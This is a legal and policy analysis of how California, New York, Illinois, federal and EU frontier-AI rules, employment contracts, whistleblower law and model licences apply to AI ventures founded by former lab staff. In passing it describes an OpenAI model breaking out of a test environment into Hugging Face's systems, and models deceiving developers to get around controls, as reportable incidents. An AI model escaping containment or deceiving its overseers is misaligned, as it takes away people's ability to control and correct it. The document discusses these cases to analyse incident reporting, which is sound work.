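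SB 53's lighter tier, for smaller frontier developers, would add little to what some ventures already publish. Thinking Machines' model card for Inkling gives the release date, licence, languages, types of output and intended uses, which is most of what the tier would require. A reader could not tell from those details whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

The lighter tier also has no penalty. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from large frontier developers. In Bovens's terms, a smaller company has to explain some of its conduct but faces no consequence under SB 53 if it refuses. New York's penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, also apply only to large frontier developers.

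New York and Illinois otherwise add duties mainly for large companies. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a large frontier developer to file a disclosure statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. A privately held developer must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it. That list would help show who owns a venture like Discovery Loop, if the venture were large enough to have to file one. Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has occurred.

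Illinois uses the same thresholds, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms. Its main addition is the audit. Under the Senate-passed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor can have no financial interest in the company and must see unredacted documents. The company must publish the findings within 30 days, with redactions. An outsider could therefore see more than a company's published framework, but only at companies in the large tier.

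Because all three state laws base a company's size on its revenue in the previous calendar year, a venture can grow for months before the heavier duties begin. A company that earned nothing in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 would first count as large in January 2028. By then, its most capable model might have been on sale for a year.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would use a different test. A large frontier developer must have had revenue above $50 million and AI-related development spending of at least $1 billion over the preceding 36 months. The government would recalculate both at the start of each month. The printed bill garbles the compute threshold, but Trahan's summary confirms that it is 10^26. Developers in a "very large" tier, with revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion, would need continuing assessment by a licensed outside body.

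A startup would reach the bill's revenue threshold much sooner than California's. But the large tier requires both revenue and spending, so a venture with no revenue would not fall into it even if it spent billions. The bill would also let the federal attorney general seek up to $1 million per violation per day from any frontier developer, however small its sales.

The EU has no revenue test. Revenue affects only the maximum fine, which is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with no sales could still be fined up to €15 million.

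### Who controls the company

Under SB 53's revenue test, a developer adds its affiliates' revenue to its own. An affiliate is a person or company "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" the developer, directly or indirectly.

Suppose 30 researchers at a lab with $20 billion in annual revenue want to train a model using 2 × 10^26 operations. In one version, the lab sets up a company for them and keeps 60% of the votes. Although the company has no sales, the lab's revenue makes it a large frontier developer from the day it starts training. It must publish and follow a safety framework, and the attorney general can penalise it if it doesn't.

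In another version, the same 30 people resign, raise money from investors who don't control the company, and start the same training run. Their former employer's revenue no longer counts, so the new venture doesn't have to provide a framework or summaries of internal risk, even though the model is the same. It must still report serious incidents and, if it deploys the model, publish a short transparency report.

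The ownership records discussed earlier therefore matter legally. If Alphabet controls Discovery Loop, Alphabet's revenue of hundreds of billions of dollars a year would put Discovery Loop in the large tier once it began training a frontier model. If Alphabet is only an investor and cloud supplier, its revenue doesn't count. SB 53 does not define "control", so there could be a dispute over whether an investor has it if a shareholder agreement lets that investor veto major decisions. Nvidia's reported $5 billion investment in Safe Superintelligence would matter only if it came with control, and there's no public sign that it did.

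Only revenue is pooled in this way. A spin-out that trains a small model does not become a frontier developer just because its parent once trained a large one. The parent keeps its duties for its own models, including any that the spin-out's staff use.

The federal bill defines an affiliate as an entity that controls another, or is controlled by it, "through an intermediary". Read literally, that leaves out a parent that owns its subsidiary directly, as in the most ordinary kind of spin-out. This is probably a drafting mistake, but if Congress passed that wording, a controlled spin-out could argue that its parent's revenue doesn't count.

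### What triggers each duty

A company can pass every threshold and still have nothing to publish yet, because many duties wait for an event.

Under SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a frontier model. It doesn't have to publish a transparency report until it "deploys" the model, which means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving someone access mainly to develop or evaluate the model doesn't count as deployment. A venture could therefore probably let outside testers try its model without publishing a report, and it might argue that the same exception covers investors who want to judge whether the model works.

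Using a model internally creates a regular duty only for large developers, who must send the state summaries of the risks. A smaller venture could use a frontier model to automate its own research for years without sending one. Discovery Loop plans this kind of work, but it has not disclosed how much computing power its models take.

A company must report incidents whether or not it has deployed anything, but California's definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, and so does a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If a startup's model broke out of a test environment and into another company's systems, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, and nobody was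 hurt, the startup might not have to report it, depending on whether the model had deceived the startup and how serious the danger was. The FRONTIER Act would cover any loss of control and any theft of weights, even if nobody was injured.

Most duties under the EU AI Act start when a company places a model on the EU market. The Act doesn't cover research and development before that point, and its preamble also excludes a model that a company uses purely internally, unless the company needs it to provide a product or service to others or its use affects people's rights. The duty to notify the European Commission can start earlier, since a company planning to sell in Europe may know before it finishes training that the model will pass 10^25 floating-point operations of training compute.

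### Safe Superintelligence and the revenue test

Safe Superintelligence has raised billions of dollars but still has few legal duties. It has no known revenue or released model, and nobody outside the company seems to know how much computing power it has used.

Suppose the new venture has spent $3 billion and trained a model with 5 × 10^26 operations, five times the American threshold. It would be a frontier developer under California law. If neither it nor any affiliate had revenue, it would not be a large frontier developer, and spending another $3 billion would not change that.

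Under SB 53, the company would not have to publish a safety framework or send the state summaries of internal risks. It would not have to publish a transparency report either, because it had deployed nothing. It would have to report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading the public about catastrophic risk. The duty not to mislead might apply to the company's promise to keep safety ahead of capabilities, though a promise that vague would be hard to prove false. The law also exempts statements that a company makes reasonably and in good faith.

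The company would not fall in the FRONTIER Act's large tier either, since it would pass the spending test but fail the revenue test. That could change if interest counts as gross revenue, a term that neither SB 53 nor the bill defines. A company with $5 billion in the bank at 4% interest earns $200 million a year, well over the bill's $50 million threshold. Accountants usually report interest separately from sales, so Safe Superintelligence would have a good argument that it doesn't count. At the same rate, a company would need more than $12.5 billion in the bank to pass California's revenue test on interest alone.

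The bill would still let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, deployment or internal use of such a company's model if the Secretary found that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. No state law in this group gives the government that power, which would apply to any frontier developer, whatever its revenue. But the Secretary would first have to know about the danger, and a company in the lighter tier would have few duties to report it before something went wrong.

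In SB 53's findings, California's legislature accepted that models from smaller companies "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future and might need further legislation. For now, it chose to avoid burdening companies behind the frontier. That aim is reasonable, and a revenue test is easy to check from a company's accounts. But revenue can be a poor guide to whether a company is behind the frontier, especially when investors will pay for years of research before the first sale. The California Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the law's definitions by January 1, 2027.

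### What New York took out of RAISE

An earlier version of New York's law would probably have treated Safe Superintelligence differently. The bill that the New York State Assembly first considered counted a company as large, whatever its revenue, if it had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models, including at least one that cost more than $5 million. The company in the invented example above would have qualified easily. A newcomer planning to pass those thresholds would also have had to write and publish a safety protocol before it began training.

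The bill still contained the spending test when the legislature passed it in 2025, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Hochul objected that the bill placed broad duties on large models "without adequate specificity". The amendments repealed the article and replaced it with one that closely follows California's law, including its revenue test.

They also removed a rule on distillation, the practice of training a smaller model on a larger one's output so that it gains similar abilities with much less computing power. The original bill covered any model distilled from a frontier model, and the version that passed narrowed this to distilled models whose computing cost more than $5 million. The amended act covers a distilled model only if it passes 10^26 operations on its own.

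This could matter a great deal to a venture founded by former lab staff, who know how to get useful training data out of a large model. Raschka notes that Inkling's later training began with synthetic data from open-weight models, including Kimi K2.5. Under the old rule, someone would have had to check whether any of those models had passed New York's compute and cost tests. The rule would have covered Inkling only if one had, and there is no sign that Kimi K2.5 did.

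The amendments also removed a clause on transfers. As introduced, the bill would have made the buyer responsible if a developer transferred all its intellectual property rights in a frontier model. The amended act instead requires a large frontier developer to renew its disclosure statement when ownership of a frontier model changes (New York State Senate, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026). The state might therefore learn of a sale. But a buyer that has never trained a frontier model isn't a frontier developer under the act, so it may have no duties for the model it acquired.

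Even the original clause would have missed the licence-and-hire deals with Inflection and Character.AI, because neither startup gave up all its rights.

The first bill would also have required courts to look past the corporate structure when affiliated companies had set it up to avoid liability unreasonably. The amended act does not contain this provision. It would have helped against a lab that moved risky work into an undercapitalised subsidiary, but it would not have covered a venture that the lab had no part in.

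### Where the ventures stand, and what applies to all of them

The table shows how the tests apply to three real ventures and the invented spin-out. The entries are estimates where a company has not disclosed its compute or ownership.

| Venture | SB 53 now, RAISE and SB 315 from 2027 | EU AI Act | FRONTIER Act, if it passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines, for Inkling | No duties; Inkling used about a ninth of the compute line | Probably the systemic-risk duties | No duties for Inkling |
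| Safe Superintelligence | Lighter tier if it has begun training above 10^26; otherwise none | Few or none before it prepares to enter the EU market | Lighter tier on the same condition, with daily penalties |
| Discovery Loop | Lighter tier at most for now, unless Alphabet controls it | Same as Safe Superintelligence | Lighter tier at most for now, unless Alphabet controls it |
| Controlled spin-out training with 2 × 10^26 operations | Large tier, because the parent's revenue counts | Systemic-risk duties if it enters the EU market | Large or very large tier, if the affiliate wording covers direct control |

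A company that falls below every threshold still has to obey ordinary law. SB 53 and RAISE both leave duties under other laws in place, and the FRONTIER Act would preserve generally applicable laws and laws that protect children.

Product liability has no minimum for computing power or revenue. Someone injured by a defective product can sue a company of five people, and the judge in the Garcia case was willing to treat a chatbot app as a product for some purposes. A new EU directive expressly treats software as a product, and it applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026. It won't cover Inkling's July release, but it would cover a model that a venture releases next spring. Liability gives a company a reason to be careful, but a small company may not have enough money to pay for the damage from a disaster.

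Consumer law also applies to companies of any size, though it has little effect on one with no customers. American federal law forbids deceptive business practices, so a startup that sells a model as thoroughly tested when it isn't could face an investigation. California's Unfair Competition Law may go further, because it lets the attorney general act against business practices that break other laws. An attorney general could try to use it against a smaller frontier developer that ignored SB 53, since SB 53 keeps existing remedies in place. The company would reply that the legislature had deliberately limited penalties to large developers, and it isn't clear who would win.

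Under SB 53, a company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must report incidents to California, even if it has no revenue. Reporting to the state is voluntary for companies below that threshold. The EU's threshold is lower, so if Inkling caused a serious incident, San Francisco-based Thinking Machines would probably have to tell the European Commission, but SB 53 would not require it to tell California.

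## Setting the terms on which people leave

The laws on frontier AI place duties on companies, while the duties that follow a researcher into a new job come from the old lab's employment contract and anything the researcher signs when leaving. Labs write these documents to protect their business, so the documents cover secrets in detail but barely address public safety.

### What the usual terms protect

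A confidentiality clause normally outlasts the job and covers code, training methods and test results. Even without one, a lab can sue under trade-secret law. An assignment clause gives the lab whatever a researcher invents while employed there. California's Labor Code exempts inventions that employees make entirely in their own time and with their own equipment, but not those related to the employer's business, which for an AI researcher is nearly everything. The lab's claim to new inventions ends when the researcher leaves. In *Whitewater West v. Alleshouse* (2020), a federal appeals court refused to enforce a clause that also claimed inventions an employee made after leaving.

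Suppose a researcher knows how to remove a model's safeguards in an afternoon. The confidentiality clause in their contract forbids publishing the method, which is good for the public, although the clause exists because the method belongs to the lab. The same clause forbids telling an outside tester how weak the safeguards are. The contract doesn't stop the researcher from founding a company and training a model with no safeguards, as long as they use none of the lab's secrets.

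The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 makes one exception. People can reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Much of what worries safety researchers is legal, so the exception doesn't cover it.

### Non-competes and paid notice

A non-compete clause stops someone from joining or founding a rival for a set time. California voids nearly all of them for employees, and since 2024 an employer there breaks the law just by putting one in a contract. The main exception lets people who sell a business promise the buyer not to compete with it. OpenAI therefore could not legally make Anthropic's founders wait before starting a competitor.

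English courts will enforce a non-compete if it is reasonable. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind, which is based in London, had imposed non-competes of six months on some staff and a year on some senior researchers, and kept paying them during that time. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind research director who had moved to Microsoft, publicly urged people not to sign.

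A year's wait could help safety by accident, because what a researcher remembers about training a frontier model goes out of date quickly. But the lab chooses whom to hold back, and it will choose the people most useful to rivals, who may not be the ones with the most dangerous knowledge. A non-compete that covers only rivals leaves a researcher free to join a regulator the next day, but someone serving a long notice period is still an employee and usually can't take any other job, including one at an organisation that tests the lab's models.

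### Suing over secrets

California companies can't stop people from leaving, so they sue over what those people take. In September 2025, xAI sued OpenAI in federal court in San Francisco, alleging that OpenAI had hired away xAI's staff to get its source code and methods for running data centres. OpenAI denied this and called the suit harassment by xAI's founder, Elon Musk. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint in February 2026 because she found that xAI had described what its former employees did without showing misconduct by OpenAI itself. She allowed xAI to amend the complaint.

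xAI's trade-secret case against OpenAI was about who owned the information, and neither company had to show that it would use the information safely. If xAI had won, the court could have awarded it money or ordered OpenAI to stop using the secrets. xAI could also have settled and let OpenAI keep them. Trade-secret law leaves people free to use their general skill and experience, which is most of what the founders of a new venture bring. A lab can still use even a weak suit to slow a small competitor, which has to pay lawyers and hand over documents.

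### How OpenAI's non-disparagement terms came out

In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to promise never to criticise it. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. The agreement also barred them from mentioning that it existed, which helps explain why few outsiders had heard of it.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign, putting nearly $2 million at risk (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the equity provision. Vox then published company documents that contained the provision and were signed by executives, including Altman. Within about a week of the first story, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity and released them from the promise, unless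 the promise was mutual.

No court or regulator ordered any of this. Sayidali and colleagues credit the press coverage and say the law offered Kokotajlo little protection. That coverage depended on someone being willing to lose a large sum of money by talking.

That June, Kokotajlo and 12 others published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* counted 11 signatories who had worked or still worked at OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. They asked AI companies to:

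- stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and stop punishing critics by withholding money they have earned
- set up an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert body
- let current and former staff raise concerns in public, as long as they protect trade secrets
- not retaliate against people who make confidential information about risks public after other channels have failed.

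The last request is the most contentious, since a company would have to accept that an employee might be right to publish its secrets. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the signatories called the company reckless but gave few details. The complaint is reasonable, but the signatories could answer that their confidentiality agreements covered the details.

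A lab can also influence former staff with favours. When Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024, partly over limits on what he could publish, the company offered him funding, computing credits and early access to models. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) reports that Brundage had not decided whether to accept, because the help might compromise his independence or appear to.

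### The October 2026 dismissals

On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI had asked METR to examine the breach independently, and Korbak was METR's technical contact, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

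OpenAI told CBS News that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). It told NPR that each had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with outside evaluators (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). OpenAI wrote in an internal memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." It has not published its evidence.

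Press accounts add some details that OpenAI left out. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that the company suspected the researchers of leaking model designs to an outside expert. OpenAI reportedly checked their personal phones and found that they had set messages to disappear in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, another AI safety group (Constantin, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, 2026). The company had recent reason to worry about insiders because one of its engineers had been arrested and accused of bugging an executive meeting room.

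The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. Korbak says he was told only verbally that the reason was how he communicated with METR. He says "talking to METR was my job." Balesni says the company told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She had once needed access to the inbox for recruiting, and says she had asked the IT department to remove that access.

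Critics pointed out that two days before the firings became public, OpenAI's president had signed a White House accord committing AI companies to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), written with Amber Scorah and the former DeepMind researcher Alex Turner, argues that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then fired people for allegedly doing so. All three writers campaign for whistleblowers, and they too lack access to OpenAI's evidence. In late October, 20 House Democrats asked OpenAI what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why this justified firing them.

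Both accounts could be partly true. A person can break an information rule while doing honest safety work, and disappearing messages may conceal a leak or just be someone's usual privacy setting. Such messages also erase evidence that might have cleared the researchers. When someone's job is to explain a company's failures to outsiders, a manager looking for a breach of a broad confidentiality rule will probably find one. OpenAI could reduce that risk by writing down, before an investigation starts, what its staff may show the evaluator. The fired researchers worry that the company will instead give evaluators less access.

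### Whom whistleblower law protects

Even if the three had gone to METR or Redwood only to warn of a danger, California's whistleblower rules would probably not have protected them. SB 53 added a section to the state's Labor Code that bars a frontier developer from punishing a "covered employee" for making certain reports or from using a contract to prevent them. FindLaw's copy of the section lists who may receive such a report: the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. The list does not include outside evaluators or the press. In *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, LawAI, a legal research institute, doubts that "federal authority" includes members of Congress.

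A covered employee is one responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". This could mean just a few people on the safety team, or it could include everyone who works on information security, since theft of model weights can be a critical incident. Early drafts also covered contractors, board members and corporate officers, according to the San Francisco Public Press, but the legislature narrowed the final version to employees.

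SB 53 protects reports of either a violation of the act or a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, which it limits to risks of mass casualties or huge losses. California's older whistleblower law protects every employee in the state, but only when they report broken laws.

| Who reports | A catastrophic danger that breaks no law | A broken law |
|---|---|---|
| Safety employee at a company training above 10^26 operations | Protected | Protected |
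| Other employee at the same company | Depends on how courts read "covered employee" | Protected |
| Contractor | Not protected | Not protected, unless a court treats them as an employee |
| Former employee | Unclear | Unclear |
| Employee of a venture below 10^26 | Not protected | Protected |

SB 53's new section does not mention former employees. It stops a frontier developer from enforcing a contract that silences a "covered employee", and a court might apply this to an agreement that someone signed on their last day. But a court might also decide that a person who has left is no longer an employee. It is therefore unclear whether the section covers what OpenAI did in 2024, when it used equity as leverage over departing employees. The older law is clearer about the next job. Its text, which appears in a recent California bill, *AB 1221*, bars an employer from retaliating against an employee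 for having blown the whistle "in any former employment", so a venture can't punish a new hire for having reported their old lab.

Small ventures get uneven coverage. The new section has no revenue test, so it would cover the safety staff of Safe Superintelligence if the company has begun training above 10^26 operations. Thinking Machines' Inkling falls below that threshold, so it doesn't bring the company under the section. Only large frontier developers must provide an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share reports with directors every quarter.

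The burden of proof favors employees who sue. Once they show that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have fired them anyway. A judge can also order temporary relief, and must consider whether the firing would make colleagues afraid to speak up. But the civil penalty is at most $10,000 per violation, which is negligible for a company with $500 million in revenue.

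That help is available only for certain kinds of reports. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive who had objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said it fired her for sex discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Harm to children from a chatbot would rarely meet SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk, so to qualify, she would probably have had to show that she had reported a violation of the law.

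New York's general whistleblower law is broader. It covers former employees and contractors, and it protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, with no minimum number of deaths and no computing threshold.

### The federal bills

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would close most of these gaps. The text published by the U.S. Congress covers former employees and independent contractors. The House version defines an employer as nearly anyone who pays for work, according to congress.wiki, so it would protect staff at a company of 43 people as well as at Google. It would also ban retaliation after the job ends. Workers could report a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security without having to identify a broken law.

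A year after the Senate bill was referred to committee in May 2025, BillTrack50 listed no further action. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues considered the amendment the best chance of a vote. Like the FRONTIER Act, the proposals will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before the session ends.

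The bill would still leave some ways to silence people. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, wants the bill to forbid confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements that discourage reports. The Securities and Exchange Commission already has such a rule for reports of financial wrongdoing. AIWI also wants the bill to protect people who go public when other channels have failed or the danger is imminent, much as the 2024 letter asked.

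### What a leaver could promise

Whistleblower law protects people who warn about their old lab, but it doesn't require those who start a new company to run it safely. A lab could try to create such a duty by asking people to accept safety terms when they leave.

**Keeping hazardous knowledge secret.** A departing researcher could promise not to reveal a short list of hazardous information, such as a way to get a model to give instructions for making a weapon. The lab could enforce this promise like its other confidentiality terms, but the public could do nothing if the lab chose not to. A short list would hardly limit where the researcher could work, but the lab might list its best training methods as hazardous. In *Brown v. TGS Management* (2020), a California appeals court refused to enforce confidentiality terms so broad that they kept a trader out of his own field. An outside body could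 write the list instead, and the lab would need to let departing researchers discuss the listed information with regulators and agreed evaluators.

In **an exit interview about unresolved risks**, the lab's safety officer would ask which dangers the researcher had raised, which were still open, and who would take over the work. The board would get a written record, and the researcher would keep a copy that left out secrets. The interview would not restrict mobility. The officer should ask only about work at the lab, to stop the lab from using the interview to spy on a future rival.

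If a large frontier developer put the interview in its published safety framework, SB 53 would require the company to carry it out, and the attorney general could seek a penalty if it didn't. The lab should hold the interview before the researcher's last day, while they still count as an employee and SB 53 may protect what they say. The lab's lawyers may object, because a plaintiff could use a file of unresolved risks against it, as Garcia used Google's research on LaMDA. The interview preserves information the old lab would otherwise lose, but it does nothing about the new venture.

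A promise to publish a safety policy before a large training run is the only one of these promises that covers what a founder does next, and it is the hardest to enforce. The founder's former lab would have to go to court to stop a competitor's training run, and judges would have good reason to suspect its motives. The lab would also struggle to show that the missing policy had cost it any money. If several labs agreed to impose the same term, they might break antitrust law. In 2010, Google, Apple and four other companies settled a federal antitrust case over agreements not to recruit one another's staff.

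Researchers have the most power to negotiate before they join, so they could ask then for an exit interview and written permission to talk to evaluators. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that a few have such scarce skills that their pay packages have reached hundreds of millions of dollars. Labs have much less influence over people who are leaving, unless they pay them or threaten their equity.

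### A clause, and where it fails

A short version of the promise to publish might read:

> For two years after leaving, the researcher will not help any company they control to train a model using more than 10^26 operations until that company has published a safety policy. The California Attorney General may enforce this promise.

A California court would probably strike down an agreement that restricts departing researchers from training large models. Training a large model is lawful work, and the state voids contracts that keep former employees from lawful work, even when the restriction is narrow. A lab might break the law just by asking a researcher to sign such an agreement.

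If the clause survived, a founder could get around it easily. Five founders with a fifth of the votes each could say that none of them controls the company. The company could publish a one-page promise to be careful, which might count as a safety policy. It could also train a model well below the threshold, like Inkling, or wait two years. Adding definitions would fix some of this, but a longer clause would look more like a non-compete.

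The last sentence is weak too. A private contract can name the attorney general, but it can't require the office to check how much computing power a startup has used. Without that sentence, only the lab could enforce the promise, and it could waive the promise in exchange for shares in the startup. The researchers most likely to skip safety work would also be the least likely to sign.

Courts would be more likely to enforce the promise if the new company made that promise to another business. In *Ixchel Pharma v. Biogen* (2020), California's Supreme Court held that judges should weigh a restraint between businesses by its effect on competition, instead of voiding it automatically. The promise would also bind the company no matter which founder controlled it, and the company could make it to a business it still needs.

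## Attaching safety conditions to licences, investment and computing power

A founder who is no longer covered by a lab's safety policy still needs chips, money and, eventually, customers. Some founders also build on another company's model or license its technology. Any of these suppliers, investors or customers can refuse to deal with a new company, which gives them more bargaining power over it than the founder's former employer has.

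### The four parts of a condition

A workable safety condition has a trigger that brings it into force, a duty the venture must then carry out, a way to check that it has done so, and a remedy if it hasn't. In a contract between a startup and the cloud company that rents it chips, they might look like this:

| Part | Term in the contract |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The startup uses 35 million chip-hours in a year, not counting any that it can show went to serving customers |
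| Duty | An outside tester from an agreed list tests its most capable model for help with weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research |
| Means of checking | The cloud company counts chip-hours from its own bills, and the tester tells it whether the model stayed within agreed limits |
| Remedy | The cloud company cuts the startup's chips by nine-tenths until the model passes; an arbitrator settles disputes within ten days |

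Suppose the startup rents 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. It uses 1.2 million chip-hours a day and reaches the trigger on the thirtieth day, about halfway to California's frontier-model threshold of 10^26 operations. If the model hasn't passed its test by then, the cloud company cuts the startup to 5,000 chips. At that rate, the second half of the run would take more than nine months instead of one. The founders can avoid most of the delay by booking the tester early. The cloud company doesn't have to read their code at any stage.

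A startup could avoid triggering the clause by splitting its training run between two cloud companies, so the contract should require it to declare the computing power it uses elsewhere. The startup and its cloud provider could also agree to drop the clause at any time, which is harder to prevent. They could give the tester a right to enforce the clause too, or at least publish it so that outsiders would notice if it were removed.

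The best-known real example is much vaguer. In May 2026, SpaceX, which had taken over Elon Musk's AI company, leased a data centre called Colossus 1 to Anthropic. Musk wrote on X that SpaceX could "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity." Roytburg (2026) pointed out in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago* that the clause was not in the press release and may not be in the contract. Euronews (2026) could not confirm it either.

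Even if the clause exists, its trigger could mean almost anything. *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026) assumes that Musk would decide what counts as harm. As Musk described it, the clause doesn't require Anthropic to do anything in advance, so SpaceX has nothing to check. The remedy is so drastic that SpaceX would probably hesitate to use it for anything short of a disaster.

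The exit terms both companies have disclosed are clearer but slow. Cape Fear Advisors (*Anthropic and SpaceX*, 2026) compared the companies' filings and found that either side can cancel on 90 days' notice, but only after fixed periods that end in January and March 2027. If one of Anthropic's models did something terrible in December 2026, SpaceX could not use these terms to take back any chips until about April 2027.

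### Inkling's licence and its use policy

Thinking Machines released Inkling under Apache 2.0, as Willison reported. This licence irrevocably lets anyone use, change and pass on the model for any purpose. Yet under Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), anyone who downloads the weights agrees not to use them, or any modified version, for a long list of purposes, including helping to make biological weapons, attacking power grids and writing malicious code.

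The policy and the Apache 2.0 licence are poorly matched. A user complained on Thinking Machines Lab's Hugging Face page that the policy restricts what the licence allows, and suggested explaining the extra terms in a NOTICE file, which Apache 2.0 lets developers attach. That might make the terms easier to find, but it wouldn't make them part of the licence, because NOTICE files are for information only under Apache 2.0.

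The policy is probably a separate contract between Thinking Machines and each person who downloads the weights from the company. The Apache Software Foundation (2026), which wrote the licence, considered a similar arrangement for Google's Gemma 4 in a draft review of AI companies' terms. It concluded that the use policy linked from the model's page is not part of the Apache licence. The draft does not cover Inkling.

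A separate contract might not bind everyone who downloads the model. American courts generally enforce online terms only against people who had fair notice of them and showed that they agreed. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), a federal appeals court refused to hold a shopper to terms that the retailer had only linked at the bottom of its web pages. Anyone who downloaded Inkling without having to click to accept the policy could likewise argue that it doesn't bind them.

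People who get the weights elsewhere have an even better argument that the use policy doesn't bind them. *Inkling - Independent Apache 2.0 Mirror*, a copy on Hugging Face, offers the model under Apache 2.0 alone and states that the policy is not a condition of downloading or using it. The page showed only 25 downloads in a month, but one such mirror is enough for anyone who wants to avoid the policy. Nvidia also hosts Inkling under its own model agreement and lists the policy only as a reference.

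Thinking Machines could have put the restrictions in the licence. Meta does this with Llama 4, and its use policy still applies when someone passes the model on, according to the Apache Software Foundation. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a federal appeals court held that someone who breaks a condition of an open-source licence may be infringing copyright, which makes it easier for the owner to get a court order to stop them. Under a separate contract, Thinking Machines would probably have to sue for breach and prove its losses, and the policy names no remedy. However, it is unclear whether copyright protects model weights at all.

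Some developers already put precise commercial conditions in their model licences. Liquid AI's *LFM License*, which adapts Apache 2.0, ends commercial rights for companies with annual revenue above $10 million. Alibaba requires companies that sell access to its largest Qwen3.8 model to get a separate licence once their revenue passes $50 million over twelve months. A developer could write a safety condition the same way, for example by ending the rights of anyone who trains the model further with more than 10^25 operations and doesn't publish test results. The licence would no longer count as open source by the usual definition, so some users would choose other models.

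Inkling's policy has no such condition. A company that builds a product on the model must tell users about any serious risks it knows of, but it doesn't have to look for them. A startup could make Inkling much better at hacking, do no testing, and still comply with the policy, as long as it didn't use the modified model for anything on the list.

Now that the weights are public, Thinking Machines can't see who is running them. The policy will have little effect on anonymous users, but it may still influence a funded startup, because investors' lawyers usually check which licences a company depends on.

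### Hosted access

Thinking Machines has far more control over customers who use models on its servers, through a service called Tinker, than over those who download them. Under Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* (2026), it may monitor what Tinker customers do, suspend them immediately if they break its use policy or pose a security risk, and end the contract for any reason with written notice. Anthropic also makes its usage policy a condition of access to its models. Hosting therefore lets a developer monitor users and suspend them quickly, neither of which it can do after a download.

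Thinking Machines reserves the right to monitor customers and suspend their access, but it doesn't have to do either. Suspension also does little to restrict access to Inkling, since a customer who loses access to Tinker can download the same model that day.

### A review board that Microsoft bypassed

When one company licenses technology directly to another, it knows who has the technology and can ask for stricter safety conditions. Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board, whose processes date from 2021. According to Microsoft, the two companies agreed on capability thresholds that trigger a review before a model's first release, and they used the process for several models, including GPT-4.

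But Microsoft tested GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India without the board's clearance, according to Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet summarising an investigation by the New Yorker. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. Microsoft first denied using GPT-4 there, then confirmed it. The researcher Jacob Hilton said the incident was "kind of completely ignored." The arrangement specified when clearance was required, but Microsoft could go ahead without it and apparently faced no consequences.

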